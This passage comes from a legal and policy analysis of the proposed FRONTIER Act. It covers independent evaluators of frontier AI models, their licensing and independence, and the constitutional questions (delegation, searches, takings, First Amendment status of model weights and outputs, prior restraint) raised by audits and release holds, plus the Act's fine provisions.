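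Auditors are allowed access to all the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The developer may restrict their notes, forbid copying and require them to work on its premises. Those limits make sense for information about pathogens, but they would make it harder for a second expert to check an auditor's work.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days. It is unclear whether the government would see more than that, because the audit provisions give Commerce only the redacted version, while a general provision on redactions requires developers to send Commerce unredacted copies. Congress should specify which provision applies.

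### The six-monthly assessment

A very large developer must also retain an IVO, which judges whether the developer's risk controls are good enough for both released models and those used internally. The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each report simultaneously to the developer and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems, and the IVO has another seven to give an opinion on whether those corrections are enough. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report again within seven days. It must also refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order.

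Neither the audit nor the assessment is a test that every model must pass before release. If the company in the example were very large, it could receive a good assessment in January, release a new chatbot model in February and hear nothing more from the IVO until July. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment in the meantime, but the company would not have to delay the release for it.

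### Licensing, independence and loss of a licence

An organization that wants to become an IVO must submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications. IVOs would therefore design their own tests, subject to Commerce's approval and minimum requirements. Expert panels on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, could advise the Under Secretary on licences.

The case for this design is that private organizations can hire specialists quickly, update their methods without waiting for Congress, and compete to find better ones. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the independent verification model, welcomed the bill. It naturally favors its own idea, but it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers.

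The licensing standard may be too strict to work. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find every element of the applicant's plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that reliable methods for severe risks do not yet exist. If so, the Under Secretary would have reason to refuse every applicant. Developers need not hire an IVO until a year after Commerce licenses the first one with capacity to take clients, so the duty to hire one might never begin.

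Keeping evaluators independent is also difficult. The Act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids making the auditor's pay depend on the result. For IVOs, it leaves the details to Commerce's rules on conflicts of interest and funding, but requires each applicant to show that it is independent of the AI industry. Yet an IVO's main customers would be the few developers large enough to need one, so it might soften a report to keep a client even if its fee were fixed.

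An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan arranged for some auditors to be assigned at random, paid fixed fees from a central pool and occasionally rechecked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. It is hard to tell how much each change mattered because the experiment introduced them together. Congress could adopt all of them by having Commerce assign IVOs at random, pay them fixed fees from a fund that developers finance, and recheck some of their work.

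The rules on losing a licence would partly offset the pressure to please clients. Commerce must revoke a licence if the IVO loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or relies on obsolete methods. It must also do so if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO would therefore have good reason to look for faults, but also to protect itself by recommending every precaution it can think of.

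Losing the licence would be the main sanction for careless work, because the Act largely protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without any protection, few organizations could afford to take on the work. Congress could give IVOs more reason to be careful by allowing claims for gross negligence up to a fixed limit.

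*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for establishing the Under Secretary, on whose office all of this depends, in a single line of the definitions and then assigning that official a long list of duties. Large developers' registration fees would cover only the cost of running the register, so Congress would have to find other money for licensing and overseeing IVOs.

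### Whether the standard gives Commerce enough guidance

Congress may not give away its legislative power, so when it leaves a decision to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court (2025) applied this test to a fund that subsidizes communications services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay for the fund, and Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount without setting a figure.

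The challengers argued that the FCC could therefore collect as much as it liked. The Court disagreed, 6–3. It reasoned that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, since 500 pizzas would not be a sufficient order for five people. Congress had also limited the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and widely used. The Court has found only two statutes too open-ended under this doctrine, both in 1935, and has upheld instructions as broad as setting air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

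The FRONTIER Act's standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", would probably pass too, because the Act's definitions give Commerce a goal and some limits. The phrase is vague by itself, but the Act defines it as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The Act also defines which risks count as catastrophic.

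A challenger would reply that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy. According to Notice & Comment, the three main opinions in *Consumers' Research* all emphasize the scale of the power and the statutory context, which lower courts may develop further. The Act's narrow coverage would help the government, since very few companies would need an IVO. The choice of Commerce would also help, because the president controls that department, and Justice Kavanaugh's separate opinion said that giving such power to independent agencies raises constitutional problems. In June 2026 the Court declined to hear an appeal seeking to change or replace the test, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*.

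A constitutional standard can still be hard to apply. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits but worries that it could contribute to a $10 trillion pandemic. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. If it is 1 in 400, the expected harm rises to $25 billion and the model fails. No existing biological test can distinguish between those probabilities. Read literally, the standard would also pass a very valuable model whose developer had refused a cheap safeguard that would halve the risk. Congress could fix this by also requiring developers to adopt any reasonable safeguard.

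*Consumers' Research* also supports Pannu's proposal that CAISI keep a list of dangerous biological capabilities. Congress described the subsidized services as an "evolving level" that the FCC would update, and the Court accepted this because the criteria stayed the same. CAISI could likewise revise its list every six months if the statute fixed the criteria for listing a capability, such as whether it materially increases someone's ability to cause a pandemic.

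### How much power a private evaluator may hold

Courts also limit how much government power private bodies may exercise. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Congress then passed a new law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which an agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

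The fund in *Consumers' Research* raised the same issue because a private company estimated the fund's costs each quarter. The challengers complained that the FCC almost always accepted the estimates. The Court thought it was enough that the estimates needed the FCC's approval to take effect, however readily the FCC gave it.

On this reasoning, IVOs are mostly safe because they recommend corrections but can't fine a developer or stop a release. Their weak point is the power to demand access, because a developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day even though no official would have to approve the demand first.

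Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a private body can hold enforcement powers under a federal agency's supervision. In 2020 Congress authorized a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) explains that the authority can issue subpoenas, conduct searches and impose fines. The Sixth Circuit upheld the scheme in December 2025 because the authority is "subordinate to" the commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded in June that *Consumers' Research* did not change its earlier ruling against the authority. It held that being able to review a penalty afterwards did not give the commission control over the investigation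 that led to it. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold while the authority seeks Supreme Court review.

The FRONTIER Act has a reasonable chance of being upheld even under the Fifth Circuit's approach. That court contrasted the racing authority with the private body that regulates stockbrokers, because the Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce the brokers' rules itself and can remove the body's registration. Commerce could similarly revoke an IVO's licence, and only government lawyers could sue to collect penalties. The access provision would be safer if penalties began only after the Under Secretary endorsed the IVO's demand.

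A developer would gain little by arguing that a vague standard and a private assessor are unconstitutional together even if each is lawful alone. The Fifth Circuit relied on such a theory in *Consumers' Research*, and the Supreme Court rejected it.

The racing litigation also raises a question under the Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers get their positions. In September, Supreme Court Report listed a petition asking whether Congress had to follow the clause when it gave the authority its powers. Writing for the Cato Institute, Berry (2026) argues in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that if Congress gives a private entity government power, its directors need the same kind of appointment as federal officers. IVOs would be less exposed to this argument than the racing authority, because they would compete for clients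 and could not write binding rules or punish anyone. A single private evaluator with power to block releases would be much more exposed.

### Entry to premises and demands for records

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business refused to let a federal safety inspector in without a warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with him. But the Court also held that an inspector can get a warrant by showing a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to visit, even without evidence of a violation. CAISI could meet this standard by scheduling yearly inspections of every developer above the compute threshold.

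Inspectors need no warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen vehicles and parts because the state had a substantial interest in stopping car theft, needed surprise inspections to do so, and had limited by statute when and what officers could inspect.

AI development probably doesn't count as a closely regulated industry yet. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards) and declined to add hotels. It struck down a rule that required hotels to show their guest records to police on demand, because police could arrest an owner on the spot for refusing, before a neutral official had considered the objection. The government could argue that frontier models,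 unlike hotels, pose a clear danger to the public. But Congress could avoid the dispute by letting developers object to an administrative judge before facing a penalty.

The FRONTIER Act's access provisions contain no such procedure. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect a penalty, so a judge would eventually hear the developer's objection. By then, a month's refusal could have cost the developer up to $30 million. Congress should pause the penalties while a prompt, good-faith objection is pending.

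The Fourth Amendment can still apply when the government uses a private evaluator. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug and alcohol tests that private railways conducted under federal rules as government searches, although it upheld them. An IVO that demands records under a statute and reports to Commerce would probably also count as acting for the government.

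Remote testing avoids some of these problems. Sending questions to the company's hosted model is less intrusive than entering its offices or reading employees' emails. Unannounced inspections also matter less than at a junkyard, where the owner can remove a stolen car overnight. A developer might submit a safer version for testing than the one it plans to release, but a digital fingerprint of the weights would reveal the substitution.

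### When sharing trade secrets becomes a taking

Thorough testing may require access to information that is very valuable to competitors. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that trade secrets can count as property. In that case, pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data before selling their products. The agency used some of the data to assess competitors' products and could disclose some to the public.

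Whether this was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for material that companies marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing that material in breach of the guarantee could be a taking. The Court found no taking for data submitted before 1972, when there was no such guarantee. It also found none for data submitted after 1978, because a new law set out in advance how the agency could use and disclose the data, and Monsanto could decide whether selling a pesticide was worth those terms.

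An AI mandate should therefore state its terms before developers submit anything. If a developer knows that Commerce will publish its biological test scores and keep the transcripts confidential, it will struggle to claim later that it expected the scores to stay secret. Publishing information that developers have already given CAISI voluntarily is riskier. If CAISI promised confidentiality, a statute that made the information public would resemble the EPA's use of the data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978.

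Developers would also cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without payment as a condition of selling the rest. The Court reasoned that selling raisins was not a special benefit that the government could withhold. A developer could argue the same about selling access to a chatbot. But the Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and information about their hazards. The government could rely on that distinction to require biological test results, especially when there is good evidence that a model provides uplift.

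The government would have more trouble justifying a demand for a copy of the weights. A leak could destroy much of their commercial value, and evaluators can usually run their tests on the developer's own computers. A developer with a takings claim can normally only sue for compensation, not block the programme, so the government might have to pay billions of dollars if a court found that it had taken the weights.

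To protect trade secrets, the FRONTIER Act lets developers impose confidentiality rules on IVOs and allows the public versions of assessment reports to omit secrets. It would also explicitly exempt assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which it doesn't do for its confidential risk and incident reports. But state attorneys general could choose to receive the assessment reports too, apparently without redactions, and the federal exemption doesn't cover requests under state public-records laws. Congress could extend the exemption to copies held by the states.

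## Whether holding back release restrains speech

Confidentiality rules protect a developer's secrets during evaluation, but they don't help a developer that is barred from releasing its model. The FRONTIER Act would not require approval for routine releases. A bill that Senate negotiators were drafting in September 2026 would have let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A developer would challenge such a power as a prior restraint, but the challenge can succeed only if what the government blocks is speech. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, rejected both extreme answers to that question at a congressional panel in September. She said that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, according to the transcript from NetCaucus (2026).

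### Papers, code, weights and outputs

The university in the example would publish a scientific paper, the source code it used to train its genome model, and the weights. Other people would then use the weights to generate outputs, in this case DNA sequences.

A paper describing AI research is plainly speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favour strict limits on dangerous AI, but even they expect courts to let the government suppress AI research papers only if it has hard evidence of the danger. Congress can avoid that dispute by stating that a hold applies to a model's weights or to access to the model, and never to a description of the research.

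Source code is less straightforward because programmers read it to learn how something works but also write it to make a machine do something. They write it in a language such as Python, and another program converts it into the object code that a computer runs.

### The encryption and DVD cases

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper on Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised, along with its source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) a divided three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. The majority reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. The government had argued that the rules targeted what the code did, not the ideas in it. The majority replied that expression does not lose its protection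 merely because a machine can also use it.

The opinion has no legal force. Less than five months after the panel issued it, an order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew it and granted a rehearing with more judges, but the larger panel never ruled. Lawyers still cite the opinion for its reasoning, though the original panel expressly took no position on object code.

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for a restriction, and that the government must show real harms, "not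 merely conjectural" ones. It did not decide whether the government could require a licence to post the programs, because the Commerce Department had just changed its rules.

The government did better in *Universal v Corley*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2001. Film studios had sued a publisher for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs. The court agreed that the program was partly speech, since a programmer could learn from it. But unlike a recipe, which a cook must understand and follow, a program can take effect at a single click. The judges upheld a ban on posting DeCSS because the ban targeted only the program's ability to unlock DVDs. They compared it to a ban on selling skeleton keys, some of which have slogans on them. They also gave weight to how easily anyone could copy the program and send it around the world instantly, which is equally true of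 open weights.

Under *Corley*, Congress can therefore regulate code that is partly speech by aiming the law at a dangerous function. Other courts have accepted similar reasoning. Mark and Scher cite the prosecution of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software. He argued that code is speech, but in 2008 a federal judge in Arizona let the indictment stand.

### The case that sharing weights is not speech

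None of these rulings was about weights, which no person writes. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues as follows:

1. Code is speech only when people use it to communicate with one another.
2. People do not communicate in weights. A typical model has billions of them, and even an expert cannot tell what they mean without running the model or analysing it with other software.
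3. The main use of weights is to instruct a computer to turn an input into an output.
4. Sharing weights is therefore generally conduct, and the government may restrict it without meeting a First Amendment test.

Rozenshtein supports the opening premise with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. Otherwise, robbing a bank would be protected speech because it shows people how to rob one.

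He allows two exceptions. First, restricting weights might stop people from using a model at all, which could violate their rights, although most people use hosted models and never need the weights. Second, someone might post weights as a protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win if its reasons were unrelated to the protest.

The premise about communication is the easiest to attack. Scientists publish weights so that colleagues can check a paper's claims, and the *Bernstein* majority valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and test the method. But scientists also exchange bacteria to check each other's results, and nobody thinks this makes the select agent rules censorship. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise conclude in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct.

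### The case for strict scrutiny of rules on language models

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, starts from a different description of the technology:

1. The algorithms that run a model are instructions, but the weights are data on which those instructions operate.
2. In a language model, the data represent a body of writing, and writing is pure speech.
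3. Developers select and weight the training text so that the model represents the world in a certain way. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection of other people's posts as expressive, even though algorithms did much of the selecting.
4. Data can be speech even if nobody can read them. Nobody can read the marks on a compact disc either, and the First Amendment protects music that states no particular idea.
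5. A law aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models therefore restricts pure speech and must survive strict scrutiny.

The comparison with a compact disc is imperfect because a disc plays back a song that someone recorded, while a chatbot produces sentences that nobody wrote. Paradis acknowledges this difference but finds nothing in existing law that makes it matter. Justice Barrett suggested a possible reason it might matter in her separate opinion in *Moody*, where she asked whether a person has made an expressive choice if a company leaves the decision to an AI tool.

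The conclusion also depends on treating a rule about a model as a rule about its message. That is true of China's requirement that AI systems follow socialist values, which Paradis discusses. It is much less true of a release hold that depends on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, since the developer could still train the model to be conservative, liberal or rude. Paradis also accepts that some national security laws have survived strict scrutiny.

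### Mark and Scher's middle position

Mark and Scher consider the parts of a model separately. They argue that the algorithms for training and running it are probably speech, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but that the weights probably are not. Outputs are protected when a person uses the model to say something, though the model has no speech rights of its own. They compare a model to a skyscraper, where a city can regulate the lift shafts without censoring the architect's artistic choices, even though the plans show both.

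They support their view of weights by comparing weights to object code, which they believe the Ninth Circuit refused to protect. The panel left open whether object code is protected, but Rozenshtein reaches the same conclusion about weights without relying on that reading of the ruling.

A hold on release creates a practical difficulty because it stops several parts of an AI system at once. A company barred from opening its chatbot to the public would have kept its weights secret anyway, so the public loses the chatbot's answers. Mark and Scher therefore advise legislators to assume strong protection and write the law accordingly. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, gives similar advice about licensing weights.

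Rozenshtein has the better argument about model weights alone, because his account matches how people use them. His argument does not settle whether the government may hold back the release of a hosted chatbot.

### Users' right to receive answers

The First Amendment protects receiving information as well as providing it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the American readers, not those of the foreign senders.

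Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, reasons that a patient who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis has the same right as those readers, whoever or whatever produced the answer. He also cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Court protected video games even though players help determine what happens. Corbin Barthold makes a similar argument in a 2026 paper for TechFreedom, a think tank, and thinks most current proposals to regulate outputs would fail strict scrutiny. His examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from chatbots, which target content much more clearly than a hold for testing does.

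A court in Florida was more cautious. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot developer over the death of her teenage son, and the developer asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. Conway declined because she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to a news report on MTSU's First Amendment site. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, she wrote that the developer had compared chatbots to other protected media but had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The case then settled, so the ruling is one trial judge's provisional view, formed before anyone had presented evidence.

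A company whose chatbot is held back from release would probably have its best argument in its users' rights. The government would answer that users can put the same questions to every model already on sale. It would also point out that *Lamont* concerned a law that singled out mail for its political content.

Some of a model's answers are not protected speech. The *Corley* judges cited a case in which a court refused to protect instructions for building an explosive device. Since 1999, federal law has also made it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while intending or knowing that the person will use it in a violent crime. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) argues generally that the law should punish people who misuse AI instead of restricting the tool. Holding back release raises a harder question than banning dangerous instructions,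 because it also keeps the model's harmless answers from the public.

### DNA sequences and university research

Paradis limits his argument to language models. He assumes that a protein-folding model receives only the protection that scientific data generally receive. The university's genome model was trained on DNA, so the university cannot argue that its weights represent a body of human writing.

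A developer could argue that scientific data are themselves speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court saw a strong argument that records of which drugs doctors prescribe are speech, because facts are the starting point for much of what people say. Biologists likewise publish and discuss DNA sequences. Rozenshtein considers a version of this argument, comparing weights to the raw output of a DNA sequencer. He replies that even if such data have protection, people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe nature.

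The sequences a genome model produces are harder to classify than prose or software. In *Corley*'s terms, a sequence resembles a recipe, because someone must still make the DNA and use it. But a benchtop machine can make DNA directly from a file, even if its owner doesn't understand the sequence. As laboratories automate more of the remaining work, a dangerous sequence will look more like a program, and the government's case for regulating it will improve.

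The university's other advantage is its academic purpose. Bernstein and Junger were both academics trying to explain something, and the AAUP, which represents university teachers, filed a brief arguing that Junger's source code was protected expression. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal judge struck down a contract term that required researchers on a government-funded artificial heart project to get approval before publishing preliminary findings. The university could argue that its weights are part of its findings. That argument is stronger for a laboratory publishing weights alongside a paper than for a company selling access to a chatbot, although companies have speech rights too.

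The academic setting makes a judge more likely to see the release as communication. But it does not change what others can do with the weights, which *Junger* allows a court to consider when weighing the government's reasons.

### Bans on publication

If a release has some protection, courts must decide how far the government may restrict it in advance. They distrust prior restraints more than later punishment, because a punished publisher has at least reached the public and a jury can judge what was actually published.

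In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a law that officials had used to get a court order shutting down a Minneapolis newspaper. The newspaper was viciously antisemitic and had accused the officials of tolerating gangsters. The Court suggested, however, that the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three. Justice Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice White joined him but stressed in his own opinion that Congress had not authorized orders blocking publication. A testing statute would supply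 that authority, but it would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the closest precedent for a ban on information about weapons. A magazine planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had researched from public sources and interviews. Congress had restricted such information in the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article. He feared it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, although he did not think it would let a reader build one. Such help is close to what biologists now mean by uplift. Another newspaper then printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

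A judge who followed *Progressive* might block the release of weights for a model that clearly helped people make a pandemic pathogen. But *Progressive* is a single trial court's decision, and no one disputed the danger of hydrogen bombs. The way the case ended also shows a weakness in any hold on open weights. The best Chinese open models are only about three months behind, so a court might conclude that a long American hold would restrict speech without preventing the harm.

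### Permits and their safeguards

A statute that made every developer above a threshold wait for approval would be a permit system rather than a restriction aimed at a particular publication. Courts have separate rules for permit systems.

Ronald Freedman deliberately showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the system lacked safeguards. The Court held that a censor who wants to block a film must go to court and prove that the First Amendment does not protect it. The censor may hold up the film only briefly before the court considers the matter, and the court must decide promptly.

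In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a group that wanted to legalize marijuana challenged a rule requiring permits for large events in parks. The Court unanimously upheld the rule and did not require the *Freedman* safeguards, because the rule applied to picnics and football games as well as rallies, regardless of what anyone planned to say. The Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and allow courts to review their decisions.

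| | Maryland film censorship (*Freedman*) | Chicago park permits (*Thomas*) | Encryption exports (*Bernstein*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for refusal | Obscenity or harm to morals | Thirteen listed grounds, such as unpaid damage from an earlier event | Conflict with national security or foreign policy interests |
| Deadline for a decision | None | 14 days, which officials could extend to 28 | 90 days, but none if officials referred the case to the president |
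| Court review | Available, but with no promise of speed | Available | None |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld | Struck down in an opinion later withdrawn |

Requiring officials to prove their case fits badly with the usual model for approving dangerous products. A drug company must prove that its drug is safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration can reject the drug without proving otherwise. Mark and Scher recommend that AI developers likewise prove their models safe before release, but they also list the government's burden of proof among the safeguards a permit system needs. Congress could reconcile the two by requiring the developer to submit complete test results and the agency to justify any refusal in court.

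It is also uncertain who must start the lawsuit. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for sex shops and similar businesses, three justices thought the city did not have to go to court, because an owner with a business at stake would sue anyway. Three others wanted to keep all the *Freedman* safeguards. The large company could afford to sue, but a university laboratory might abandon the release instead, so a statute that covers both should require the government to go to court.

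### Whether a capability test is about content

A hold on release that doesn't depend on the content of a model's output would face intermediate scrutiny, the test from the draft-card case, *United States v. O'Brien*. The Supreme Court applied a version of it in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened TikTok's speech. They upheld it because Congress wanted to keep the Chinese government from getting data on about 170 million American users, a concern unrelated to the content of the videos. They also accepted the government's informed predictions about the danger. A court could likewise apply intermediate scrutiny to a hold on model weights without deciding whether weights are speech.

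A developer would reply that a biological test is about content, because the evaluator asks a chatbot questions about pathogens and grades its answers. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court refused to apply intermediate scrutiny to the ban on training terrorist groups, because the ban depended on whether the speakers were passing on a specific skill or specialized knowledge. A test of whether a model teaches laboratory skills looks very similar. But the government won that case even under the more demanding standard, so both sides could cite it.

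The government could cite *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), which held that a rule about signs was not content-based merely because officials had to read a sign to apply it. It could also argue that evaluators use a model's answers only to measure what the model can do. This argument works better for the genome model, whose outputs are plainly not opinions. For the chatbot, it is safer to assume that strict scrutiny applies. The standard matters because, under intermediate scrutiny, a hold can survive even if a less restrictive alternative exists, such as screening DNA orders.

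### Three kinds of hold

The large company and the university could each face a fixed waiting period, a pass-or-fail test, or an official with open-ended discretion.

A fixed waiting period is the easiest hold to defend, because no official decides whether the developer may speak. A developer might have to give evaluators access 30 days before release, but could then release the model whatever they found. If a compute threshold triggers the wait, it applies equally to every chatbot model above the threshold, whatever views its output expresses. The company would lose a month of sales, and the public would keep using the previous model. The government would still have to show that the delay does some good, for example by giving officials time to warn DNA suppliers.

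For the university, the rule would have to be triggered by biological training data, so it would single out a field of research. A court might see that as regulating a topic, although the government could answer that the type of data is the best early sign of what a model can do. The hold would be legally safer if it applied only to models trained on the most sensitive pathogen data, and if the waiting period could run while a journal reviewed the paper.

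Under a pass-or-fail test, the developer may not release a model that scores above a limit. Narrow criteria matter most, because a published test and a numerical limit leave officials little room to favour a friendly company. The hold should end automatically if the agency misses its deadline, and the agency should have to persuade a judge within a few weeks to extend it.

With those features, a hold on releasing a frontier chatbot's weights would have a reasonable chance of surviving even strict scrutiny. A hold on hosted access would be harder to defend, because monitoring use and withdrawing access are less restrictive alternatives. Congress could therefore let a company offer hosted access to a model that fails the test if its safeguards are adequate.

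A court is more likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to a hold on the genome model, but there is little evidence of uplift, and under *Junger* the government must show that the harm is real. A test that nobody has checked against laboratory results might not be enough. The hold would be easier to defend if a trial showed that a high score on the test predicts real help to a trained biologist.

**Open-ended discretion.** A rule that lets an official refuse release whenever it would be "inconsistent with national security" uses nearly the same standard that the *Bernstein* majority rejected. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a case about permits for newspaper racks on public land, the Supreme Court explained that such discretion leads people to censor themselves even if officials never abuse it. A publisher may therefore challenge such a rule without first applying for a permit.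 Londoño's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) similarly warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

This hold would probably fail for both models if a court found that releasing them was expressive. The government's best argument would be that weights are not speech at all, but that would not help it with a hosted chatbot, where users lose access to words. A deadline and court review would improve the rule only slightly, because a judge cannot easily review a decision made under a standard that allows almost any answer. Emergency shutdown orders pose a related problem, because officials may have to issue them before anyone has run a test.

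### Questions that courts have not answered

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software, model weights or a chatbot's answers are speech. In October, a widow suing OpenAI told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In Minnesota, xAI is challenging a ban on technology that creates fake nude images, a law that Techdirt's Mike Masnick considers badly overbroad (Masnick and Gellis, *strict scrutiny*). Rulings in these cases might clarify whether outputs are speech, but neither case concerns delaying the release of weights.

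Courts also have not settled how to treat a machine that can produce language. *Corley* distinguishes what a program does from what it communicates, but a chatbot functions by communicating. An appeals court could focus on the harm the government wants to prevent, or it could treat any test of a chatbot's answers as content-based. That choice would determine how much evidence Congress needs to justify delaying a chatbot's release.

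Congress does not need to predict whether courts will treat model weights as speech. A hold on release with narrow criteria, a short deadline and prompt court review would be valid if they don't, and would have the best chance of surviving if they do. The main drawback is that the government would sometimes have to allow the release of a worrying model because it lacked the evidence to hold it.

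## Penalties, emergency orders and court review

A duty to evaluate a model needs a consequence for developers that ignore it. The federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly deal more clearly with developers that never run the required tests than with those that run them, get an alarming result and carry on anyway.

### Publicity and correction plans

The mildest response to a bad evaluation is to tell the public about it. Publicity costs the government almost nothing, and a company that sells to hospitals or banks may fear it more than a modest fine. But if the government announces that a chatbot failed a test on pathogens, attackers learn which chatbot to try.

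Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer must send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a report within 30 days of receiving its IVO's assessment. The report must include the IVO's opinion of the developer's correction plan. The Act punishes lying in the report, but it doesn't clearly punish a developer that admits it will change nothing. Commerce must write rules on when correction is mandatory, but the list of violations that carry a fine doesn't mention those rules.

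The same list includes a subsection that no developer could violate, because it only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports. It omits the subsection on keeping records. The drafters may have miscounted the subsections. Congress could correct the list and add a duty to carry out the IVO's recommendations or justify a different remedy.

### Fines under the FRONTIER Act

The Act's ordinary penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. It applies to missing frameworks, audits, release reports and incident reports, and to a very large developer's failure to hire an IVO. The US attorney general would sue to collect the fine and could also ask a judge to order compliance. State attorneys general who have opted in may sue too, though a federal suit pauses theirs. The July text doesn't specify whether two states may each collect for the same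 day.

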